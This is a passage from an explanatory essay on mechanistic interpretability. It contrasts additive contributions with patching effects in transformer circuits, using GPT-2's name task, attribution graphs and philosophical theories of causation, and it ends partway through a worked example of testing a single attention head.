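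How much of a component's output survives also depends on its layer. In Oskin's main model, a vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end, while one written in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths. A large contribution from an early component is therefore weak evidence that its output reached the answer. Even the largest contributions overstate their components' effect. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components that contributed most to a prediction, the logit fell by only 42% to 50% of their summed contributions.

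Comparisons can show whether a contribution is related to the prompt. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers and also patching the component. The averaging would have revealed head 0.2's constant preference for "bottom". For a negative contribution, it helps to compare the component's contributions to other tokens. Head 10.7 lowers the token it attends to far more than most others, but most of the opposing mass in Oskin's models is not selective in this way.

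## Effect without contribution, and contribution without effect

In backup and cancellation, a component writes directly to the answer, and later components change how much that contribution affects the final output. A component can also change the answer without writing to it directly, by changing what other components write.

### Heads that steer other heads

The S-inhibition heads in the name task affect the output indirectly, by changing where the name movers attend. When Wang and colleagues patched the signals from all four heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

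S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" and pass on both the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by building prompts that kept one and inverted the other. Both signals mattered, but the position mattered more, and together they accounted for the whole average difference between the name movers' attention to "Mary" and to the first "John". A position doesn't favor either name by itself, so we shouldn't expect it to add much to either logit directly.

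These heads nevertheless have a large effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked 144 heads by noising effect, and the S-inhibition heads came first, third, fourth and sixth. The name movers, which write the answer, came tenth, twelfth and 142nd, partly because other heads compensate for them.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose there is no normalization and the stream at the last token has two numbers, the first of which is the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". A name mover copies (4, 0) from "Mary" and (−4, 0) from "John". Its attention score (the number that softmax turns into a weight) is always 0 for "Mary". For "John", it is 1.1 minus the second number in the stream. An earlier steering head writes (0, 3.3).

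| | Steering head intact | Steering head set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the steering head | (0, 3.3) | (0, 0) |
| Attention score for "John" | −2.2 | 1.1 |
| Attention to "Mary" and "John" | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Output of the name mover | (3.2, 0) | (−2.0, 0) |
| Logit difference | 3.2 | −2.0 |

The steering head contributes zero to the logit difference, but removing it lowers the difference by 5.2 and reverses the model's answer. In the identity that links contribution to total effect, the whole 5.2 comes from changes in what later components contribute, because the name mover's contribution falls from 3.2 to −2.0. The steering head's direct effect is zero because measuring it requires holding the name mover's output fixed.

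A decomposition that holds attention weights constant can't credit the steering head either. With the weights fixed at 0.90 and 0.10, the "Mary" token contributes 3.6 and the "John" token −0.4. Tracing these contributions back to earlier components still gives the steering head a share of zero, because it affects the answer only through the weights. Its share would still be zero if it wrote (0, 33). The two contributions also add up to exactly 3.2, so the decomposition gives no sign that a component is missing.

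### Effects that are almost entirely interaction

The heads that supply the S-inhibition heads are a further step away from the answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements with three unrelated names give these effects for each group:

| Group | Pure effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads (3) | −0.14 to 0.00 | 0.17 to 0.54 | 0.18 to 0.54 |
| Previous token heads (2) | −0.01 to 0.00 | 0.06 to 0.45 | 0.07 to 0.45 |
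| Induction heads (4) | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.11 to 1.08 | 0.11 to 1.06 |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | −0.02 to 0.25 | 0.51 to 1.21 | 0.38 to 1.24 |

*Ranges across the heads in each group, in units of logit difference.*

Apart from head 0.1, every head in the first three groups has a pure effect within about 0.02 of zero. Nearly all of their noising effect is interaction, meaning it depends on the rest of the model also processing the clean prompt.

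The two-token example shows why. On a prompt about Alice, Bob and Charlie, nothing the name mover copies affects the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Suppose the steering head writes (0, 0) on this prompt because no name repeats. Restoring its clean output changes where the name mover attends, but the logit difference stays at zero whatever the attention weights are. The pure effect is therefore 0, while the noising effect and the interaction are both 5.2.

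A head's pure effect can be near zero even when its contribution, which describes the clean run, is not small. The name movers have large pure effects because restoring their output also restores "Mary". Ranking by pure effect therefore identifies the heads that carry the name but misses most of those that determine which name to carry. Eight of the nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads fall outside the top 26 in this ranking, while all nine are in the top 26 when heads are ranked by noising.

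### Attribution graphs

Researchers at Anthropic applied the idea of contribution to whole chains of computation, while deliberately leaving out the steering of attention. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate a model's MLP layers using features, of which only about a hundred are active at any token. For a given prompt, they added a correction for whatever the transcoder got wrong and froze the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values from the original run. The result reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly, and makes the input to each feature a sum of contributions:

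$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ combines all the linear paths from $s$ to the target feature $t$, including those through the frozen attention heads. The sum $h_t$ is the input to the target's activation function. The sources also include token embeddings and the transcoder's errors. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, from the prompt to the output.

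In one example, an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for writing each word's initial in the right place. "National" hardly contributes. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by influencing attention, an effect the graph can't show.

Researchers treat an attribution graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, separate paths carry the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98, so only the last digit was wrong. More generally, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the first feature affected the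 second. One layer after a perturbation, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

These results are good evidence that the contributions predict effects over a few layers. But Ameisen and colleagues also held attention at its original values in the perturbation experiments, so neither the graphs nor the experiments would have detected a feature that mattered only by changing where heads attend.

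Attribution graphs that hold attention patterns fixed sometimes omit the feature a researcher most wants to find. Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but omits how the model selected that option. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. Newer methods have often kept the simplification. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the description of attribution graphs, still blocks credit from passing through queries and keys, and *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, treats attention weights as constants.

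### Attributing the attention scores

Contributions can explain attention too if the researcher decomposes the scores. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that a score is a product of two streams, one at the position doing the attending (the query side) and one at the position it may attend to (the key side). If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

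$$\text{score} = x_q^\top W x_k = \sum_i \sum_j f_i^\top W g_j$$

The $f_i$ are the parts of the query-side stream $x_q$, the $g_j$ are the parts of the key-side stream $x_k$, and $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much of each connection in the graph each head carries, to identify which heads' scores need explaining.

At the second "Aunt", they found that the relevant heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. To test this, they reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in those heads' attention score calculations. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other common names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, and suspect that later heads were compensating, as in the Hydra effect. When they froze the attention of the other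 heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions.

The clearest example of what the original graphs missed is how Haiku answers questions about a banana's color. It answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red, but in both cases the graph led back to similar features on the word "banana", which didn't explain the different answers. The difference was in which attention heads carried the information. One set attends to "banana" when the color fits, and another does when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries shifted their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

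This method explains attention scores but not attention weights, each of which depends on the scores at every position. In the two-token example, attention to "Mary" rises from 0.25 to 0.90 although its score stays at 0. A researcher who decomposed only that score would miss the steering head, which works by lowering the score for "John". Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to identify the ones that affect attention to another position.

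Other researchers look for the directions in which queries and keys match. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts and attribute attention scores to them. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* identifies signals between tokens that have a provable causal relationship to where a head attends.

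Explaining a score still doesn't determine how much credit the component behind it should get for the answer. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) addresses this by dividing a head's credit equally among its queries, keys and values, then dividing each third among the components that wrote to it. In a test on GPT-2 small with 100 prompts from the name task, and with layer 0 excluded, the S-inhibition heads typically ranked first among inputs to the name movers' queries but only about tenth among inputs to their keys. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' path-patching results, although Chen and colleagues replaced no activations.

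The ranking is impressive, but the amount of credit depends on details that don't affect the model's behavior. With the default settings, this rule would give the steering head in the two-token example a credit of −0.125. Most of the score for "John" comes from the steering head, and "John" counts against the answer, so the head gets negative credit for the little attention that "John" still receives. If the steering head instead raised the score for "Mary" by 3.3, and the other scores were adjusted to keep the gap between the two names the same, its credit would be +1.125. Every attention weight and output would be unchanged, because softmax depends only on that gap. The head's total effect is 5.2 in both versions.

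Chen and colleagues avoid this problem with a separate score for how strongly a component affects later heads' attention through their keys. It measures how much the component's part of the attention scores varies between positions, so adding the same amount to every attention score doesn't change it. They compared components within the same layer in five Pythia models. Average rank correlations between this score and the damage from removing the component's output from the input to later attention layers ranged from 0.72 to 0.86.

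### Dependence that does not chain

The answer depends on the name movers, the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads, and the answer also depends on the S-inhibition heads. Dependence doesn't always carry through a chain in this way. Mueller illustrates this with an example he credits to the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder.

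The boulder endangers the hiker but also prompts the escape, so its two effects on the hiker's survival cancel. Complete backup has the same structure. The later component depends on the first, and the output depends on the later component, but removing the first leaves the output unchanged.

According to Halpern, dependence does chain from A through B to C if A can bring about every possible value of B and every path from A to C goes through B. Mueller doubts that individual neurons, heads or features often meet these conditions, because many components influence each one and many paths go around it. The whole residual stream could serve as a bottleneck, but it is too large a unit to explain much.

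This matters for circuit searches that keep a component only if it noticeably changes the model's output. Mueller's example is Pythia-70M, which predicts "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3. An earlier study found a circuit for this behavior that included a layer 3 feature for continuing sequences. Nothing in the circuit fed into that feature, so the circuit didn't show what activated it.

Mueller repeated the search with one change, measuring effects on the feature's activation instead of on the predicted token. The new circuit showed how the model builds the feature. Features in layer 0 detect particular numbers, features in layer 1 detect sequences of numbers in any order, and features in layer 2 detect increasing sequences. Another chain leads from commas to features for comma-separated lists of numbers. The original search had left these steps out, presumably because each had too little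 effect on the final prediction.

However, including every local dependency would make circuits unmanageably large. The new search also found features for numbered citations, which may reflect the texts Mueller used more than how the model continues a sequence.

### Components that both prompts share

The reverse case, contribution without effect, needs no special mechanism. If a component writes the same vector on the clean and corrupted prompts, swapping one for the other has exactly zero effect in both noising and denoising. For example, if the toy head from the earlier sections wrote (7, 0) on both prompts, it would have no effect but would still contribute 2.8 to the logit for "Mary".

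Ferrando and Voita found signs of this when they compared their information flow routes, which score connections by closeness to the sum, with circuits others had found by patching. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the routes consisted largely of heads from the known circuit, but several heads outside the circuit appeared in nearly every route. When Ferrando and Voita subtracted how often each head appeared in routes for prompts with three unrelated names, the extra heads disappeared from the result. Ferrando and Voita describe these heads as generic, meaning the model uses them for both kinds of prompt.

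The previous token heads largely disappeared too, and Ferrando and Voita conclude that these heads are not specific to the task. However, subtracting scores compares only the sizes of contributions, while patching swaps the vectors themselves. A previous token head copies information about "John" on one prompt and about another name on the other, so its scores can be equal even though its vectors differ. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results, head 4.11, a previous token head, has a noising effect of 0.45. A contribution of the same size on both prompts therefore does not show that a component has no effect.

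Chen and colleagues' results need the same caution. They traced credit back from the S-inhibition heads, first on prompts from the name task and then on matched prompts with three different names:

| Head | Role in the known circuit | Share of credit, name repeats | Share of credit, no name repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Duplicate token head | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| 5.5 | Induction head | 3.0% | 0.3% |
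| 0.11 | None | 13.9% | 14.4% |
| 0.1 | Duplicate token head | 10.8% | 14.7% |
| 0.10 | Duplicate token head | 12.1% | 9.1% |

Heads 3.0 and 5.5 lose almost all their credit when no name repeats, as expected if they detect repetition. The heads in layer 0 keep most or all of theirs, and Chen and colleagues compare them to a constant bias. That description may suit 0.11, but 0.1 and 0.10 have noising effects of 0.18 and 0.17. A head's credit can be large and mostly steady while a smaller part of it changes with the prompt.

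### Whether the choice of contrast makes patching fragile

Ferrando and Voita also used their routes to argue against patching. Their example is the greater-than task, in which a model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The original study of this task replaced the last two digits of the first year with 01. When Ferrando and Voita built routes for prompts with 01, the heads that mattered on the original prompts mattered there too, so subtracting their importance on one set of prompts from their importance on the other left little. When they used 00 instead, the heads that the original study had identified became less important, so they stood out in the comparison with the original prompts.

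Their explanation is that 01 still requires the model to compare numbers, since 00 would be wrong. This can't be the whole reason, because 00 isn't later than 00 either. The difference may depend as much on how GPT-2 handles the digits 00 as on the logic of the task.

They conclude that patching is fragile and its results subjective, because a person has to choose the contrast and that choice changes the results. They add that patching works only for predictions that fit a template, and that it is slow. On the name task, their method took 5 seconds, while an automated search based on patching took 8 minutes.

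The greater-than experiment is weaker evidence than it seems because it compared routes rather than patching effects. A head that encodes the starting year can be equally active for 32 and 01 but write different vectors, which patching would detect. The general point about contrasts is still correct, since the induction heads in the name task drop out of the top ranks when the two names are only swapped.

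The ranking's dependence on the contrast need not be a defect, because the contrast is part of the question. Replacing the names with three unrelated ones shows which components matter to the difference between a sentence with a repeated name and one without. If the names are swapped instead, a name repeats in both sentences, so the comparison shows which components matter to the choice of "Mary" over "John". Induction heads should rank high in the first comparison and low in the second if they detect repetition. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that the induction heads were visible because of the unrelated names. Different rankings from the two contrasts may both be right, provided that the researcher reports which contrast produced each.

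This reply works only when a researcher can find a suitable contrast and knows what it leaves unchanged. Chen and colleagues could separate task-specific credit from constant credit on the name task, but had no matched prompt for doing so on the greater-than task. Most ordinary text has no obvious contrast. Ferrando and Voita still applied their method to 1,000 sentences of web text in Llama 2, and found that heads that attend to the previous token and heads that join fragments of a word were important across many kinds of prediction.

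## Which measurement supports which claim about mechanism

Researchers offer both contributions and counterfactual effects as evidence about a model's mechanism, but they define "mechanism" differently. Mueller and colleagues point out that in the study of causality, a mechanism is a chain of causes and effects. Interpretability researchers often use the word more loosely, for whatever they find when they reverse-engineer a network. Without a shared definition, someone could argue that only contributions are real evidence of mechanism, or that only counterfactual effects are.

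### An argument for each measure

Someone who trusts contributions can argue as follows:

1. The mechanism behind an answer is the process that produced it on this run.
2. Replacing a component's output creates a different run, in which a different process produces the answer.
3. So effects describe the altered network, and only contributions describe the mechanism.

Someone who trusts counterfactual effects can argue the opposite:

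1. To claim that a component belongs to the mechanism is to claim that it makes a difference to the answer.
2. A component's share of a sum does not show that the answer would be different without it.
3. So contributions are only descriptions, and only effects are evidence about the mechanism.

Complete backup is awkward for the argument that a component belongs to a mechanism only if removing it changes the output. In the earlier example, one component writes the whole answer of 2, and a later backup adds only what is missing. Removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so by this argument neither belongs to the mechanism. Judging by contributions is sensible here, because the first component wrote the whole answer and the backup added nothing.

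The argument for contributions has difficulty with cases where one component completely erases another's contribution. Suppose one component adds 2 and a later one subtracts whatever the earlier one added, so the output is always 0. The earlier component did contribute 2, but the output would have been the same if it had written nothing. Reporting the later component's −2 as well is less misleading, but it still doesn't show that the −2 was a response to the earlier component.

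The premise that a mechanism is what happened on one run suits questions about particular events better than general ones. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) separates claims about particular events, such as that David's 30 years of smoking gave him cancer last year, from general claims, such as that smoking causes cancer. Most claims about circuits are general. Mueller and colleagues want an account that explains how a model will generalize, which a record of past runs can't provide alone. Contributions are also an incomplete record of a single run, since they leave out heads that act by changing where other heads attend.

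Replacing a component creates a different run but leaves the model's weights unchanged, so each later layer computes the same function on a different input. If a later MLP removes 70% of whatever it receives, that is a fact about the original model, and a researcher finds it out through the altered run. The objection that the run is different is stronger when a patch produces a state that no prompt would. But it can't rule out effects in general, because a component's direct effect exactly equals its contribution when the component is replaced with zeros and the divisor is frozen.

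The same equality is also a problem for the argument for effects. If only total effects count as making a difference, the argument is wrong about backup. If direct effects count too, it is right about backup, but then a component's share of the final sum also measures a difference, the one that removing the component would make with everything else held fixed. So neither argument rules out the other measure.

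### Production and dependence

Philosophers reached a similar impasse over ordinary causes. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* argues that the word "cause" covers two relations: dependence, where the effect would not have happened without the cause, and production, where the cause helps bring about the effect. The two usually occur together, but Hall gives examples in which only one holds.

In an example credited to Steve Yablo, Suzy throws a rock at a bottle while Billy launches a "Smart Rock" with sensors, a computer and its own propulsion. The Smart Rock is programmed to make sure the bottle shatters exactly when and how it would from Suzy's throw. Suzy's throw is perfect, so the Smart Rock never intervenes. Her rock shatters the bottle, but without her throw the bottle would have shattered at the same time and in the same way. Similarly, when a network component has a backup, removing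 the component may make no difference to the output, however finely the output is measured.

Hall's other main example has dependence without production. Suzy is flying a bomber, and Billy, hundreds of miles away, shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, although nothing passes from him to Suzy or to the target. The S-inhibition heads in the name task have a similar role. They keep the name movers from attending to "John", and that attention would have lowered the score for "Mary". The parallel is loose because the name movers receive a signal from these heads.

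Hall thinks that whether one event produces another depends on the process connecting them and the laws of nature, not on what else is nearby. Contribution works in much the same way. If a developer deleted the backup from the model above, the earlier component's contribution would still be 2, but its total effect would rise from 0 to 2. Contribution therefore corresponds more closely to production, and total effect to dependence.

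The philosopher Wesley Salmon offered a more physical account, in which a cause passes some conserved quantity to its effect. Mueller finds this appealing but asks what the conserved quantity in a transformer would be. The logit is a natural candidate because contributions add up to it in the final sum. When those contributions are traced back through earlier steps, however, the total stays the same only because researchers choose rules that preserve it. They could divide a product of 6 between its two factors as 3 and 3 or as 4.8 and 1.2, and both would add up to 6. Physicists can't choose how much momentum one billiard ball gives another. Conservation therefore supports the idea that components produce the final logits, but gives little support to the exact shares that a rule carries back through nonlinear steps.

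In *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, McDonnell draws a related distinction with almost the same name as the one in interpretability. He describes a firing squad of eight whose bullets would each have been fatal. Every shooter contributed to the death, but no single shooter made the difference between life and death. The similar wording can mislead, because McDonnell's "contribution" means any difference, however slight, to how an event happened, rather than a share of a sum.

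McDonnell's idea of making a difference is more useful here because it depends on which difference someone wants to explain. For example, tension caused the tennis player John McEnroe to serve awkwardly, but it did not cause him to serve. Similarly, replacing the names in the prompt with three unrelated ones can show why GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", but not why it predicts a name at all. Once a researcher has chosen which difference to explain, it is an objective question which components made it.

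Not all philosophers accept that there are two kinds of causation. In *Metaphysics of Causation*, Kistler (2025) reviews six families of theories and concludes that none gives a complete analysis, although some help distinguish useful concepts, including contributing, direct and actual causes. Interpretability researchers can use these distinctions without waiting for philosophers to agree on one theory.

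### Freezing the backup

Halpern's theory of actual causation is a counterfactual theory that nevertheless handles backup. Let $X = x$ be what actually happened to the suspected cause, which may be one variable or several, and let $\varphi$ be the outcome. In the 2015 version, $X = x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if three conditions hold:

1. $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both happened.
2. For some alternative value $x'$ and some set of other variables $W$ with actual values $w$, setting $X$ to $x'$ while holding $W$ at $w$ prevents the outcome:

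$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\; \neg\varphi$$

3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions also let other variables take values they never had. To test whether Suzy's throw was a cause, one could imagine that Billy had not thrown. This made Suzy's throw a cause, but the definition needed extra conditions to avoid making Billy's throw one too. The 2015 version allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. If Suzy's rock arrived first, Billy's never hit the bottle. With that fact held fixed, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw.

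The same step works on the backup, because setting the earlier component to 0 prevents an output of at least 1 only if the researcher also freezes the backup at its clean value of 0. The earlier component is therefore an actual cause of that outcome, and the calculation is the same as the one for its direct effect of 2. McGrath and colleagues asked whether the component responsible for an output is the layer that has the effect in the intact network or the circuits that compensate after an ablation, and suggested that actual causality might help answer this. Under that definition, the component that wrote the answer is responsible in this example.

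A direct effect large enough to change the outcome establishes actual causation, but a direct effect of zero does not rule it out. Measuring a direct effect requires freezing every other component, while Halpern's definition of actual causation allows freezing any set of them, including none. Removing a steering head with a direct effect of zero may still reverse the answer when nothing is frozen, which would make the head an actual cause.

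Halpern's definition also gives a yes or no answer, which can depend on the alternative values the researcher allows. The idle backup wrote 0. If the researcher may set it to −5, the output falls to −3, and the backup counts as a cause even though it did nothing. If the researcher allows only values the backup can produce, from 0 to 2, the backup is not a cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, which uses the 2015 definition, specifies another choice the analyst makes, namely which variables are suspects and which may be held fixed.

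*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) gives an example where this dependence on alternatives has a strange result. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given nothing, Jane is neither a cause of Bob's death nor part of one, because changing Julie's dose alone would have saved him. If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, the two halves would still have killed him, so saving Bob requires changing both doses and Jane becomes part of the cause. Jane did the same thing in both cases, and Dyrkolbotn argues that a theory should count her contribution in both. The same situation could arise with two heads feeding an output capped at 1. If they wrote 0.5 and 1, measuring what each head wrote before the cap would give the weaker head a contribution of 0.5, whatever the other head might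 have done.

Freezing can also give odd results when a later component erases what an earlier one wrote. Suppose the earlier component writes 2 and the later one cancels it by writing −2, so the output is 0. If the researcher freezes the later component at −2 and sets the earlier one to 0, the output becomes −2, and the earlier component counts as an actual cause of the output being 0. But the later component writes −2 only because the earlier one writes 2. If it were free to respond, it would have nothing to cancel, and the output would still be 0. A researcher who freezes later components should therefore also check what they do when they are not frozen.

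Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, asks why anyone should care what would happen without a backup, given that the backup exists. He notes that philosophers have argued at length about how to ignore a backup but have said very little about why to do so. He answers that statements about what would happen without the backup help people learn and communicate the structure of a causal model they are unsure about. He proves, for example, that a causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another exactly when changing the first can change the second with all the other variables held fixed.

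That reason doesn't transfer directly to neural networks, because researchers already know every connection in them. But they are unsure about their simplified diagrams, in which a few heads stand for the whole model. Freezing the backup helps decide whether such a diagram should have an arrow from the name movers to the answer. It is the wrong test for predicting what will happen after an ablation, because the backup will not stay frozen.

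### Keeping counterfactuals and reporting interactions

Mueller concludes that researchers should keep using counterfactual tests, although his paper is mostly about their failures. Theories that define causes by regular association can't separate causes from correlations. Theories that define causes by the shortest description of an effect may pick out variables that describe it without causing it. Many of the alternatives to counterfactual theories exist because counterfactuals are hard to observe in settings such as clinical trials, but researchers can compute them in a neural network.

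As a remedy, he recommends removing a component when it is active and also injecting its activity when it is not, then keeping the component in the causal graph if either change affects the behavior. He also recommends testing sets of components, using varied data, and building toy networks with known redundancy and backup to check whether a method finds them.

This is a good practical defense, but easy access to counterfactuals does not tell us which ones to use. In the Smart Rock story, we know everything that would have happened, yet removing Suzy's throw still gives the wrong impression of what broke the bottle. Mueller's conclusion is easier to defend if counterfactual tests include ones that hold other components fixed, as Halpern's do.

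Vaidyanathan and colleagues would have researchers report how much an effect depends on its surroundings. For a component and its bypass, the total difference between a clean and a corrupted prompt splits into three parts:

$$\text{TE} = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT}$$

PIE and INT are the component's pure effect and the interaction, as before, and PDE is the pure effect of the bypass. Noising includes the interaction and denoising leaves it out, so someone who reports only one of the two numbers has chosen, perhaps without noticing, whether to count the interaction as part of the component's effect.

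Removing interactions from the results would require searching over combinations of components, which is infeasible in a large model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow epidemiologists in treating interactions as findings. In one study they cite, drinking alcohol appeared to cause infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and to prevent it in older people, so a single figure for alcohol's effect would have been wrong for both groups.

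An interaction is easy to compute but harder to interpret. The patterns in the name task made sense partly because earlier researchers had already worked out what the heads do. A large interaction is a reason to test groups of components, while a small one gives some reassurance that the effect doesn't depend much on whether the clean or corrupted prompt is the starting point.

### A study that chose contributions

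In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) explained why they used contributions for part of their analysis even though their prompts were suitable for patching. They gave four Qwen3 and Llama models tasks that required inferring a rule from examples. In one task, a question mark stood for plus, minus or times, so "8 ? 6 = 14" and "9 ? 4 = 13" implied addition. Changing one example to follow a different rule lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points across the tasks and models. When the change made Qwen3-4B switch from a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, the wrong answer followed the altered example's rule 81% of the time.

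They suspected that earlier heads detect the conflict and later heads resolve it poorly. To find the later heads, they measured how much each head's contribution favored the correct rule over the wrong one, and how much this margin fell when they altered an example. They called the heads with the largest drops "susceptible heads" and found most of them in late layers.

They object that patching would also flag the earlier heads. Restoring clean activations in a head that picks up the conflict removes the conflict, so the later heads have nothing to resolve and the answer improves. The earlier head would then appear to help resolve the conflict, when it only passed the conflict on. They argue that contributions avoid this error because a contribution measures what a head writes given the evidence it actually received.

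This is a sound reason to avoid total effects, but not to avoid patching in general. A direct effect holds the later heads at their recorded values, so it excludes any influence an earlier head has through them. Jiao and colleagues were choosing between direct and total effects, because their score is nearly a direct effect. It subtracts a head's contribution on one prompt from its contribution on another. If both contributions used the same normalization divisor, the difference would be exactly the direct effect of swapping the head's output between the prompts.

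Jiao and colleagues' score also can't show that a late head handles conflict badly, because a head that faithfully copies the earlier heads' output would score just as high when that output is wrong. When they ablated the earlier heads, the scores of the top susceptible heads fell more than when they ablated random heads, which is consistent with both explanations.

The paper acknowledges that contributions do not guarantee causal influence, so it also reports the effect of ablating the susceptible heads. Ablating five heads in Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, raised accuracy on the altered prompts by 10.3% in relative terms. In the other three models, ablating five, eight or ten susceptible heads raised accuracy by 0.9% to 4.3%, while ablating random heads lowered it. The contributions are good evidence that these heads write in favor of the wrong rule, but the evidence that the wrong answers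 depend on them is much weaker outside the smallest model.

### Scoring a circuit by removing everything else

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well the model performs with everything outside the circuit ablated. If $\bar{C}$ is the set of components outside the circuit $C$, Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the score as

$$F = Y(\emptyset) - Y(\bar{C})$$

$Y(\emptyset)$ is the intact output and $Y(\bar{C})$ is the output with everything in $\bar{C}$ patched. A score of 0 means that the circuit reproduces the model's output. The score measures the counterfactual effect of a large set of components, even when the researcher chose the circuit by its components' contributions to the output.

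Such a circuit can fail even when the contributions used to choose it are correct. In the earlier example with a steering head, the name mover wrote the entire logit difference of 3.2, so a circuit chosen by contribution to the answer would contain only the name mover. Ablating everything else removes the steering head, and the difference falls to −2.0. The circuit's faithfulness score is then 5.2, a very poor result, although the contributions were measured accurately.

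A circuit can also get a perfect faithfulness score without having contributed to the output on the clean run, because faithfulness tests whether a set of components can produce the output alone. In the backup example, suppose the proposed circuit contains only the backup, which wrote nothing on the clean run. Ablating everything outside the circuit removes the component that wrote the answer, so the backup writes the missing 2 and the score is a perfect 0.

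Real circuits also have effects that do not behave like shares. On 1,000 pairs of prompts from the name task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated heads in GPT-2 small by giving them their outputs from prompts with three unrelated names:

| Heads ablated | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Patching every head with its activations from the corrupted prompt did less damage than patching the circuit alone, and this held for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Because only heads move information between token positions and both prompts end in the same word, patching every head gives the last token the same state it would have on the corrupted prompt. The effect of patching every head, 3.68, is therefore the whole difference between the two prompts, and the circuit's effect is 129% of it.

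The figures add up only with a cross-interaction of −2.52 (4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 = 3.68, allowing for rounding). The interaction is negative because, when the circuit is gone, ablating the other 118 heads also removes their push toward the wrong name. The effect of ablating a circuit therefore doesn't measure the fraction of the behavior that the circuit explains. A good faithfulness score has to come with the results of ablating the whole circuit and parts of it.

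### Matching claims to evidence

The word "important" can stand for any of several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| "This head wrote the name here" | Its contribution on this prompt, compared with its contributions on prompts with other right answers | A total effect, which later components may have reduced or enlarged |
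| "The model needs this head" | Its total effect on clean prompts, under more than one kind of replacement | A large contribution or a large denoising effect |
| "This set implements the task" | Results of ablating everything outside the set, the whole set and parts of it, on prompts not used to find it | Contributions that add up to the answer, or one good faithfulness score |
| "Removing this will remove the behavior" | The planned removal itself, tested on the model's answers to varied inputs | A direct effect, or a total effect on one narrow task |
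| "Nothing else is involved" | An exhaustive search, which is feasible only for a small number of components | Small effects from every other component tested alone |

The claim about removal matters most to someone who wants to change a model. Ablating a head may lower the logit difference without changing which answer comes first. Deleting weights may also have a different effect from patching an activation. Mueller cites evidence that the components with the largest causal effects aren't the best places to edit a model, and suggests that redundant or indirect causes may partly explain this. Testing the actual edit avoids having to predict its effects.

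The claim that nothing outside the known circuit is involved is much harder to support than the others, because ruling out the rest of the model would mean testing every combination of components. Researchers can report which searches they ran, including any repeated with that circuit removed, and the smallest effect they could have detected. This evidence supports the weaker claim that they found no substitute of a certain kind.

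### Testing one head

A researcher can combine these tests to study head 9.9 in GPT-2 small. Suppose they suspect that the head copies "Mary" to the output when the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

1. **Fix the question.** The metric is the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names, so the tests concern only the choice of name.

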